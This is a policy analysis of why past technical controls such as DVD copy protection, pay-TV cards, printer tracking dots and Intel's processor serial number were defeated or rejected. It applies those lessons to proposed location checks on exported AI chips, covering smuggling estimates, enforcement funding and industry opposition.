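Five conditions might explain why some controls are circumvented and others last: the person holding the device gains from defeating the control; that person can work on the device undisturbed; many devices share one secret, so a single leak affects them all; a product or country without the feature is within reach; and the maker cannot repair the control or revoke a compromised key after a break.

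*Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes two older television cases. The film industry had copy protection added to DVDs at the last minute, and in 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, helped release software that removed it. Satellite broadcasters scrambled their channels and gave each paying subscriber a smart card that unscrambled them. Pirates cloned the cards, often within months of a new design, and by mid-1995 the British broadcaster Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to piracy.

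| Control | Holder gains from defeat | Device in hand | Shared secret or code | Way round within reach | Repair or revocation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Yes | Yes | No, but one program unlocked most models | Yes, older cards | Mainly on new cards | Partly defeated in 6 months, almost fully in 15 |
| Tracking dots | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, inkjet printers | New models only | Outsiders read one code in 2005; marking continues |
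| Banknote detection | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, printing presses | Software updates, new notes | No public figures |
| Phone blocklists | Yes, for thieves | Yes | No | Yes, foreign networks | Partly | Most stolen London phones go abroad |
| Activation Lock | Yes, for thieves | Yes | No | Only as spare parts | Yes | Defeated for years; harder since 2026 |
| Clipper chip | Yes | Yes | Only a key that exposed serial numbers | Yes, other encryption | Little | Few people bought it |
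| MAX app in Russia | For some | Yes | No | Yes, a second phone | Yes, by the state | Very wide use; some keep it off their main phone |
| V-chip | Not for parents | Yes | No | Yes, another television | Seldom needed | Ignored more than defeated |
| DVD copy protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Defeated in about three years |
| DVD region codes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, multi-region players | Little | Widely avoided |
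| HDCP | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, other copies of a film | New devices only | Master key leaked in 2010; still in use |
| Pay-TV cards | Yes | Yes | Often | No | Yes | Broken and repaired repeatedly |

These entries are judgements, and the cases are few. The list probably contains too many failures, because broken controls make news and working ones may leave no record. Controls that never took effect, such as the broadcast flag, are not evidence either way.

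What the holder gains by defeating a control distinguishes the cases better than possession of the device does. In every case somebody with a reason to look had the device in hand, which made defeat possible but did not by itself make it likely. People defeated or avoided the limiter, the region codes and the pay-TV cards because doing so saved or earned them money. Printer dots last, even though owners hold the machines and one code is public, because the marks do an ordinary owner no harm.

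Whether devices share a secret predicts circumvention less well than one might expect. HDCP stayed in use after its master key leaked, and region codes failed although they had no secret to leak. A shared secret affects how far a break spreads once somebody has a reason to use it, but a break can also spread without one. Each phone's Activation Lock depends on its owner's account, and Apple can update it, yet criminals got round it for years because the same software flaws worked on many phones.

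The ability to repair a broken control best explains why pay-TV did better than DVDs. Viewers wanted to defeat both systems, and both relied on secrets shared by many devices. But the DVD industry could not change the players already in people's homes, whereas a satellite broadcaster could send out new cards for a few dollars each or change how existing cards worked by sending them instructions with the programmes.

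One pay-TV system, Eurocrypt, could also cut off a cloned card without replacing the others. Its designers placed the cards at the bottom of a tree that split in two at each branching point. Each branching point had its own key, known only to the cards below it. To exclude one card, the operator sent out a new master key encrypted with the key for the half of the tree that did not contain that card. A second message reached half of the remaining cards, and so on. Twenty-four halvings are enough for more than 16 million cards. The operator also had to replace the branch keys that the excluded card knew, which roughly doubled the number of messages. Anderson calculates that fewer than 50 messages would be enough for ten million customers.

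The five conditions leave out whether the maker wants the control to work. Makers of DVD players had little reason to enforce region codes, but no company wanted to be the one Hollywood sued. According to Anderson, each therefore wanted to have "the second most insecure player on the market". Nvidia also had mixed reasons to want its mining limiter to work, because miners were good customers. Gordon reported that in May 2022 Nvidia paid a $5.5 million fine to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for obscuring how much of its revenue had come from miners.

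### Do laws against circumvention delay it?

Some governments have tried to protect controls by making it illegal to defeat them. The best-known law is section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and also prohibits making or selling tools for doing so. A first offence committed for profit can bring up to five years in prison. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, such as unlocking a phone to use it on another network.

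The DVD case suggests that a ban on distributing circumvention tools does little against someone who publishes one for free. The US ban was already in force when Johansen's software appeared in 1999, but he lived in Norway. Film companies won injunctions against people who put the software online. Many people saw the injunctions as censorship and reproduced the code on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. Anderson thinks this spread it further. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but an appeals court acquitted him in 2003.

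Laws have worked better against people who sell tools, though slowly. Forged pay-TV cards were legal in Ireland for part of the 1990s, and pirates there supplied the rest of Europe by mail until broadcasters persuaded European lawmakers to act, which took years. Sky also won a private prosecution against Chris Cary, who had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to work out the design of Sky's card. By then, new cards had custom circuits that only a handful of laboratories could copy, so the effect of the law is hard to separate from that of the better cards. Britain banned altering IMEIs without a comparable technical improvement, and the practice continued.

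Section 1201 would probably not cover a location check on an AI chip, because the check doesn't guard a copyrighted work. In 2004 an appeals court threw out an injunction that the printer maker Lexmark had won under the section against a company selling chips for refilled toner cartridges. Congress could pass a separate anti-circumvention law for AI chips. But conspiring to break export controls already carries up to 20 years in prison, so a new law would matter mainly for people who sell the means of evasion without handling the chips. American courts could not easily reach such sellers in China.

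### Applying the predictors to AI chips

An H100 costs $25,000 or more, and a smuggler who defeats a location check gains an entire sale that would otherwise be too risky. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a 2026 criminal case against three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. The indictment alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 for customers who were really in China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

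The alleged evasion relied on deceiving auditors and inspectors and involved no attack on a chip. Prosecutors say that when the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the men showed it replica servers that did not work. They allegedly presented some of the same replicas, with false labels and serial numbers, at a later US Commerce Department inspection. The genuine servers had already left for China. One of the three men, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company is not a defendant and says its current senior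 leaders did not know of the scheme.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the company's representatives, test whether the equipment runs and look for tampered labels. A replica would also fail the attestation check they recommend, because it has no signing key.

A buyer can attack its chips in private for as long as it likes. In 2025, according to SecurityWeek, researchers showed that physical access to a server can undermine attestation, including on Nvidia's AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists an untrusted operating environment among the main obstacles to relying on a chip's security features, and suggests physical monitoring, such as tamper-evident cameras, as a partial answer. That would help in a data centre that admits monitors, but not in an undeclared one. Some proposals would have a chip erase vital data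 if someone tampered with it. However, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips, so a regulator could not simply require compliance with one.

Secrets are easier to manage because each chip can have its own key. A design flaw could still affect every chip of the same model, just as flaws in the iPhone's software affected every phone of the same model. A mistake by the maker can also affect all chips. In 2021, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed part of the mining limit from any RTX 3060 whose owner installed it, with no stolen key involved. A similar mistake with a location check could be just as hard to reverse.

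There are many ways around the control, including renting computing abroad and using older Nvidia chips that lack the feature. Checks at approved sites can also miss undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using a wider range of information about each country.

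Repairing a circumvented control would depend on which feature the chip had. A verifier could remove a compromised key from its list at once, without a tree like Eurocrypt's, because it exchanges messages with each chip separately. Nobody could then use the copied key to hide that a chip was missing, but the chip in China would go on working. Its holder could also refuse software updates, just as miners could keep an old driver. A pay-TV pirate needed the broadcaster's signal every day, and only a renewable digital licence would give a chip's maker similar control over the device.

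### Raising the cost without being unbreakable

A control that some people evade can still be worth having if, as Avellar and Grunewald argue, it makes evasion more expensive. How much it helps depends on whether a smuggler has to pay once or for every chip. Cary paid $105,000, about the price of four H100s, for the design of a card he could sell to thousands of viewers. If a flaw in a chip's protection cost $10 million to find but could be exploited on every unit, spreading that cost over 100,000 chips would add only $100 to the price of each.

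Suppose instead that each chip needed separate work costing $8,000, and that the work ruined one chip in ten. At $25,000 a chip, the ruined chips would add an average of $2,500, bringing the total to $10,500 per chip. A smuggler who made $10,000 on each chip before these costs would lose money, even though the work succeeded on nine chips in ten. The figures are invented, but the example shows why separate keys and tamper protection could matter even if a determined laboratory can defeat both.

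Delaying circumvention is also valuable, because newer models soon overtake an AI chip and a year's delay could use up a sizeable part of its useful life. The mining limiter lasted about a year before it was completely defeated.

Existing export controls offer some support for this view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" in curbing the spread of the most advanced chips, despite documented re-exports through third countries. That is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement. The argument from cost is weaker when the buyer is a government that wants chips for its military, since it might pay far more than the market price. But it would still need specialists to work on every chip, which would limit how many it could use.

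## What predicts whether people reject a control?

A control can fail even if nobody learns to defeat it, because buyers or governments may reject it. In January 1999 Intel, which then made about 85% of the world's computer processors, announced that its next chip, the Pentium III, would contain a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups organised a boycott, and by April 2000 Intel had decided to leave the number out of its next design.

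### Intel's processor serial number

Intel set a different 96-bit number in each chip at the factory. Any program on the computer could read it unless someone had switched the feature off. Intel expected companies to use the number to keep track of their machines, online shops to use it as an extra check on customers, and software makers to use it to tie a program to a single computer. In March 1999 Intel told PC makers that the number could give consumers "added confidence" alongside passwords and user names, according to a document that The Register (2000) published.

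EPIC, Privacy International and Junkbusters, a technology lobby group in New Jersey, organised the boycott. They feared that websites would refuse entry to anyone who did not disclose the number, and that companies could then follow the same person from site to site.

Intel had planned to leave the number on and supply software for turning it off. After the first complaints, it promised to leave the number off unless users turned it on. But the PC makers controlled the setting. Intel said in February that many of them were shipping consumer machines with the number off, and that the matter was not an issue for corporate users, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). Junkbusters' president, Jason Catlett, accused Intel of deceiving the public. The groups then complained to the Federal Trade Commission, as WSWS's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999)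 reported.

Some politicians wanted to go further. The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, reported that Arizona state representative Steve May planned a bill to ban Pentium III sales in his state. The European Parliament considered legal measures to keep the chips out of European citizens' computers, according to *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999*, a post on the personal blog The Silicon Underground. A panel that advises the Parliament on technology proposed the idea, and no ban followed. Chinese officials reportedly warned government offices about connecting Pentium III computers to the internet.

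People at Intel gave different reasons for dropping the processor serial number. In McCullagh's *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (2000), an unnamed Intel source said the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep". Staff from marketing, engineering and privacy had all opposed repeating the feature. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) reports that Intel officially denied that privacy groups had forced the change, although a spokesman conceded "an element of negativity". Another spokesman said security developers had not adopted the number, and Microsoft knew of no software company that used it.

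These explanations are compatible. Hardly anyone used the processor serial number, so Intel had little reason to put up with the complaints. The controversy hurt Intel's reputation, but nobody seems to have shown that the boycott reduced sales, and most PC buyers could not easily avoid Intel.

Similar numbers had drawn no objections before. Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors, which went mainly into workstations and servers. The Register's *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips* reports an anonymous Intel designer's claim that earlier Pentium II, Celeron and Xeon chips also carried the number. If that was right, people began objecting only when Intel advertised the number as a way to identify them online.

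### Why the IMEI met less protest

Every mobile phone has a similar number, the IMEI. Owners can't turn it off, whereas Pentium III owners could turn off Intel's number, yet the IMEI met no comparable boycott. The lack of an off switch therefore does not explain why people objected to Intel's number and accepted the IMEI.

A more likely explanation is the difference in who could read the numbers. A phone sends its IMEI to the mobile network, whose operator can already identify the customer from the SIM card and the bill. Any program could read Intel's number, so a website could potentially get it by persuading a visitor to run one. When smartphone apps later began collecting IMEIs, the practice became controversial, and since 2019 Google has barred ordinary Android apps from reading them.

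The benefits also differed. The IMEI lets networks refuse a stolen phone, although blocking it mostly helps people other than its owner. Home users already shopped online without Intel's number and had no obvious need for it. The IMEI had also been part of digital mobile phones from the start, whereas Intel added its number to a product people already used without one. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

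### Testing the predictors on pairs of cases

Other pairs from the consumer record allow a rough test of five possible predictors. In each pair, the two features or uses have much in common but drew different reactions:

| Possible predictor | Milder reaction | Stronger reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The owner benefits | Locating 911 callers | Telling police which tower a suspect's phone is using |
| Disclosure and debate came first | Locating 911 callers | India's order to preinstall Sanchar Saathi |
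| The owner can refuse it | Sanchar Saathi as a download | Sanchar Saathi on every new phone |
| Its use later spreads | Printer dots, which police also use on documents | Phone location data, which networks sold |
| A foreign government could use it | Apple's Activation Lock on iPhones in China | Alleged tracking in Nvidia's H20 |

Benefit to the owner is the predictor with the strongest evidence. The FCC made rules for the same phone networks on locating emergency callers and on locating suspects. The networks accepted the principle of locating emergency callers, who wanted to be found, but privacy groups and the phone industry went to court over the rule on suspects. Benefit alone doesn't prevent rejection, since people objected to Sanchar Saathi even though it helps owners block a stolen phone. Controls can also last without it, as printer dots have for decades.

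Sanchar Saathi comes closest to an experiment on choice, because the app stayed the same whether it was voluntary or mandatory. The government counted 14 million voluntary downloads, but its order to install the app on every new phone lasted less than a week. Compulsion was not the only cause of the outcry, because the vague limits on the app's future functions also contributed. People also need to be able to trust an off switch. Intel's off switch did not end the boycott, partly because the company could not guarantee how PC makers would set it.

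Regulators seem to care more than owners do about whether a feature is on by default. Few buyers noticed that Vizio's televisions recorded their viewing by default, and it was the Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey that pressed the company to ask for consent.

Disclosure has a mixed record. The White House announced the Clipper chip publicly and the FCC invited comments on the broadcast flag, but both controls met wide opposition. Disclosure lets people object earlier, when the government or the maker can still change the feature. Advance notice alone would probably not have won acceptance for the 911 rule, which also had a narrow purpose and the industry's agreement.

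Secrecy delayed protest in both banknote cases. The detection code in Photoshop stayed secret for about three months, until customers found that some files would not open. The printer dots stayed secret for about a decade because they made no visible difference to the page. Both features remained after the public learned of them. The dots survived mainly for reasons that do not depend on secrecy, such as the lack of a law to repeal, so they are poor evidence that hiding a feature eventually makes people accept it.

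A hidden feature would be riskier in AI chips than in consumer devices, because a few large companies and governments buy most of the chips and many can afford specialists to examine them. If a buyer found a secret tracking function, every later denial by an American chipmaker would be harder to believe.

Using a feature beyond its original purpose has seldom led to its withdrawal. Police used printer dots to trace documents other than counterfeit money, but few people knew, so there was little protest. Phone networks were fined for selling customers' locations, but the 911 location rule stayed in force. Fear of such uses has had more effect. Critics of Intel's processor serial number and of Sanchar Saathi objected mostly to what Intel or the Indian government might do with them later.

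No consumer case shows the effect of fear of a foreign government separately from other factors. Apple can refuse to activate an iPhone anywhere in the world, and millions of people in China own one, yet China's internet regulator objected to an alleged ability to disable Nvidia's chips. But the iPhone's lock is publicly known and protects the phone's owner. Data-centre chips also matter more to the state, and China has an industrial reason to replace them.

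CSIS cites the F-35 fighter jet, which the American allies Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. Price and a wish for independence also influenced them, so it is unclear how much the software mattered.

### The summons over the H20

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator does not seem to have published any technical evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20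 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) noted that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had made no progress since May and did not apply to the H20s that Nvidia was then selling, but the proposal alone gave China grounds to complain. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for "better location-tracking" (Taipei Times, 2025). China therefore had some basis for worrying about future chips, although nobody had shown that the H20 contained a tracking feature.

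Nvidia replied in August with a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company said its chips had no such features and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. It cited Clipper as a warning and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls.

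Nvidia argued mostly about remote disabling and said little about checking a chip's location. Its distinction between optional software and built-in controls has also become harder to maintain. Nvidia planned its location tool as an optional update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), but under the company's new requirement, foreign neoclouds no longer have that choice.

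### Industry opposition and support

The chip industry's main argument about acceptance is that tracking would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. In September 2025 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told Congress that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free". ITI (2025) offered this as a prediction and gave no sales figures. On 3 March 2026 John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, made a similar point, saying that the Chip Security Act "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". SIA (2026) supported action against diversion but rejected "blanket mandates" for mechanisms on the chips.

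Mike Flynn of ITI made the argument in more detail in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He wrote that some countries are looking to replace American software and that others have banned certain American products from government use. He called allies' worries about American technology unfounded but thought a tracking mandate would strengthen them. He also objected that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which might mean telling the US government what customers compute. Flynn would rather give BIS more money and staff.

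Other companies support the bill. In June 2026 six of them wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One was GeoComply, which checks that customers of streaming and betting companies are in permitted places. Like the chipmakers, the signatories have money at stake, because several would probably sell more of their services if the bill passed.

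In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, disputes the comparison with Clipper. Clipper gave the government a way to listen to private calls, whereas a timing check reveals only roughly where a chip is. The group describes the check as a software update that the chip's owner would control. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also quotes the 2025 text, under which the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

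The disclaimer rebuts the charge that the bill itself requires a kill switch, but it is less reassuring about later rules. According to CSIS, the study ordered in the early draft could have led the government, within two years, to require further mechanisms, such as slowing chips down. Foster, a cosponsor, already plans a follow-up bill on operating licences. A foreign buyer who accepted a location check might reasonably expect further controls, and the consumer cases suggest that this expectation could cause more opposition than the check itself.

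Supporters also argue that BIS could approve more exports if it could verify where the chips were. At present, they say, it must either restrict whole countries or accept widespread smuggling. Recent policy partly supports this argument. A reliable check might persuade officials to relax the licence requirements added for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026. But the same rule also restricts chips that serve Chinese companies remotely, which a location check can't detect. The government also relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026 without waiting for location checks.

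### Has tracking cost Nvidia sales?

Nvidia has lost a great deal of business in China since the summons, but the public evidence points to other causes. China banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. After Washington approved the stronger H200 in early 2026, Beijing restricted purchases of that chip too. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) attributes the H200 restriction to China's drive for technological self-sufficiency.

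Beijing eased its position in July 2026 and planned to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s. Each company would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. Analysts told Feng that the government wanted to relieve a shortage of computing power for training while domestic chipmakers caught up. On 14 July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

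The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $27,000 a chip, that would be about 89,000 chips, while Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, indicated that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Beijing had already been refusing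 most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that China would rather build demand for its own chips.

These decisions fit industrial policy better than a fear of tracking. Chinese officials let their leading AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia's chips. They would have had good reason to prevent this if they had been convinced that Nvidia could locate and disable the chips, though they may still think the risk is real but acceptable for commercial use. Chinese companies have kept trying to buy the chips, both legally and through smugglers, so the allegation doesn't seem to have deterred many of them.

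American policy has also cost Nvidia sales, beginning with the block on the H20 in April 2025. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule on remote access could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. BIS has issued that rule, but no government yet requires a tracking feature in an exported AI chip, and the industry has published no comparable estimate for tracking.

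The lack of measured losses does not show that tracking would be harmless. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described Huawei and other Chinese suppliers as far behind in quality and scale. While that remains true, a customer who leaves Nvidia to avoid a location check gives up a lot of performance. Customers might be more willing to leave if Chinese chips came close to matching Nvidia's.

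Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds could provide the first direct evidence. If neoclouds outside the United States began buying fewer Nvidia chips than similar American companies, they might be objecting to the tool. But Nvidia announced the requirement only 11 days after the remote-access rule took effect, and both apply to many of the same customers, so sales figures alone will not separate their effects. Surveys of customers, or a comparison with neoclouds that have no Chinese clients, would be more informative.

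## What decides whether a control achieves its purpose?

A control can survive both attackers and critics and still achieve little. Few parents campaigned against the V-chip, but few switched it on either.

A control can detect a breach, deter people from attempting one, or prevent one. Prevention means either making the attempt fail or leaving the person who succeeds with nothing useful. Tracking dots help police detect a forgery. Activation Lock prevents the buyer of a stolen iPhone from using it, which should deter thieves if the lock is reliable.

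| Control | Intended effect | What it did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking dots | Detect | Helped police look for counterfeiters | Weak: few known cases, no figures |
| Banknote detection | Prevent | Stopped users from opening images of banknotes | Good for single images, none for forgery overall |
| Phone blocklists | Prevent, deter | Blocked phones on networks that took part | Fair for blocking, weak for theft |
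| Activation Lock | Prevent, deter | Made stolen iPhones harder to use; thefts fell in three cities | Fair for use, weak for theft |
| V-chip | Prevent | Blocked programmes in the few homes that used it | Good: a year-long study and national surveys |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Prevent | Slowed mining for about a year | Good for speed, weak for any benefit to gamers |

The evidence that a feature works on a single device is usually better than the evidence that it reduced the harm it was meant to reduce. Deterrence is the hardest effect to show because nobody records the thefts that thieves decided against. Farrell knew of no study that had measured how other anti-theft measures, from lanyards to police raids on shops selling stolen phones, affected crime.

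Location checks on AI chips would mainly detect possible violations, and Avellar and Grunewald stress that officials would still have to investigate suspicious results and punish violations. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a Georgetown study of location checks. He expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. He said that could deter some smugglers, but exactly how much is "unknowable".

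### How much smuggling is there to detect?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is in units of computing power, so a newer chip counts as more than one. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

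The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method. Epoch's list of alleged cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90%. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites came to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

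The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. The total would be about 350,000 if the alleged cases made up 80% of it, and 2.8 million if they made up 10%. Epoch assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then lowered the result to allow for allegations that may be wrong, and combined it with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells.

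China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs figures from two countries often disagree for ordinary reasons too.

China would still have most of its computing power without smuggling. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production. If a control had stopped half of the smuggling, China's total would have been about 18% lower on Epoch's central estimate, with a range of 10% to 29%. These figures exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

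### Which chips would report?

Phone blocklists failed abroad because many networks didn't take part. Wide participation would be easier to get for AI chips, because so few companies design them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts American firms' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96% in late 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67%. One American law could therefore cover nearly every major maker. Covering every seller would be harder, because a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

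Chips sold before a requirement begins are a bigger problem. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. No government required location checks on any of those chips. Nobody seems to have published how many exported chips lack location checks or how many could gain them through an update.

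Still, growth should shrink the older chips' share of the total faster than it shrank that of old televisions. If the computing power sold doubles every year, chips sold before the requirement would make up half of the total after one year and a quarter after two, even if nobody scrapped any. By comparison, 18 months after the V-chip became compulsory, 60% of American parents still had no set with one. But the older AI chips would remain useful to smugglers in the meantime, and the Chip Security Act would give companies up to a year to export more of them.

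Even new chips would send no signal from a crate or a warehouse. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another interception in October. American officials have dealt with this gap by hiding tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

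A data centre cut off from the internet can't answer a timing check either, so inspectors would have to visit it. In both situations BIS would receive no reply, which is informative only if it has a registry showing which chips should be replying.

### Who acts on an alarm?

BIS has been short of money for years. CNAS (2025) found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the bureau took on far more work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the 2022 chip controls. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

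The administration has since asked for much more. For fiscal 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million and 830 positions, and proposed more than doubling the number of export control officers abroad (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Congress provided $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. For fiscal 2027, BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. The request would add 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee printed a draft spending bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, with a smaller increase, to $414.2 million, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies,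 2027* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that fines would cover the cost of new agents (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). That may hold for large American exporters, but a foreign shell company may have no assets left to collect. Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would not close the gap, which BIS's outdated technology widens. They would let private auditors do much of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

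Investigators already have leads that don't depend on a chip feature. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies advertising restricted Nvidia chips on their websites and in product catalogues. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace chips to universities and through Southeast Asia. A location check would add better leads, but the same agents would have to follow them up.

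### Who has a reason to report?

Victims without insurance gain little by reporting a stolen phone, and businesses that buy used phones may profit from not checking whether they were stolen. In 2010, 15 British phone-recycling firms, reportedly 90% of the industry, agreed to check every handset against the national register of stolen phones. Farrell saw no plans to publish any monitoring of the agreement, and thought it naive to expect every firm to refuse a phone that would sell for even more abroad.

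Nvidia and the server builders face a similar temptation. Under American law they are not responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless they know the reseller intends to divert it. BIS's guidance says that warning signs create a duty to ask questions and that a company may not deliberately avoid finding out. A location check would make it much harder to claim ignorance, which may be partly why companies don't want one. In May 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

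Two measures would change these incentives. The early draft of the Chip Security Act required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and would require BIS to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), but the House had yet to act. The bill provides no new money, since fines would finance the programme, so the deadline might pull agents away from other cases.

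### A worked example

Suppose foreign buyers hold American chips at 10,000 sites of equal size, and 100 of those sites have diverted their chips. Chips at 40% of the sites report their location. A reporting site that has diverted its chips sets off an alarm 80% of the time. Investigators follow up a quarter of all alarms. The share of diversions that they follow up is then

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.08, or 8%.

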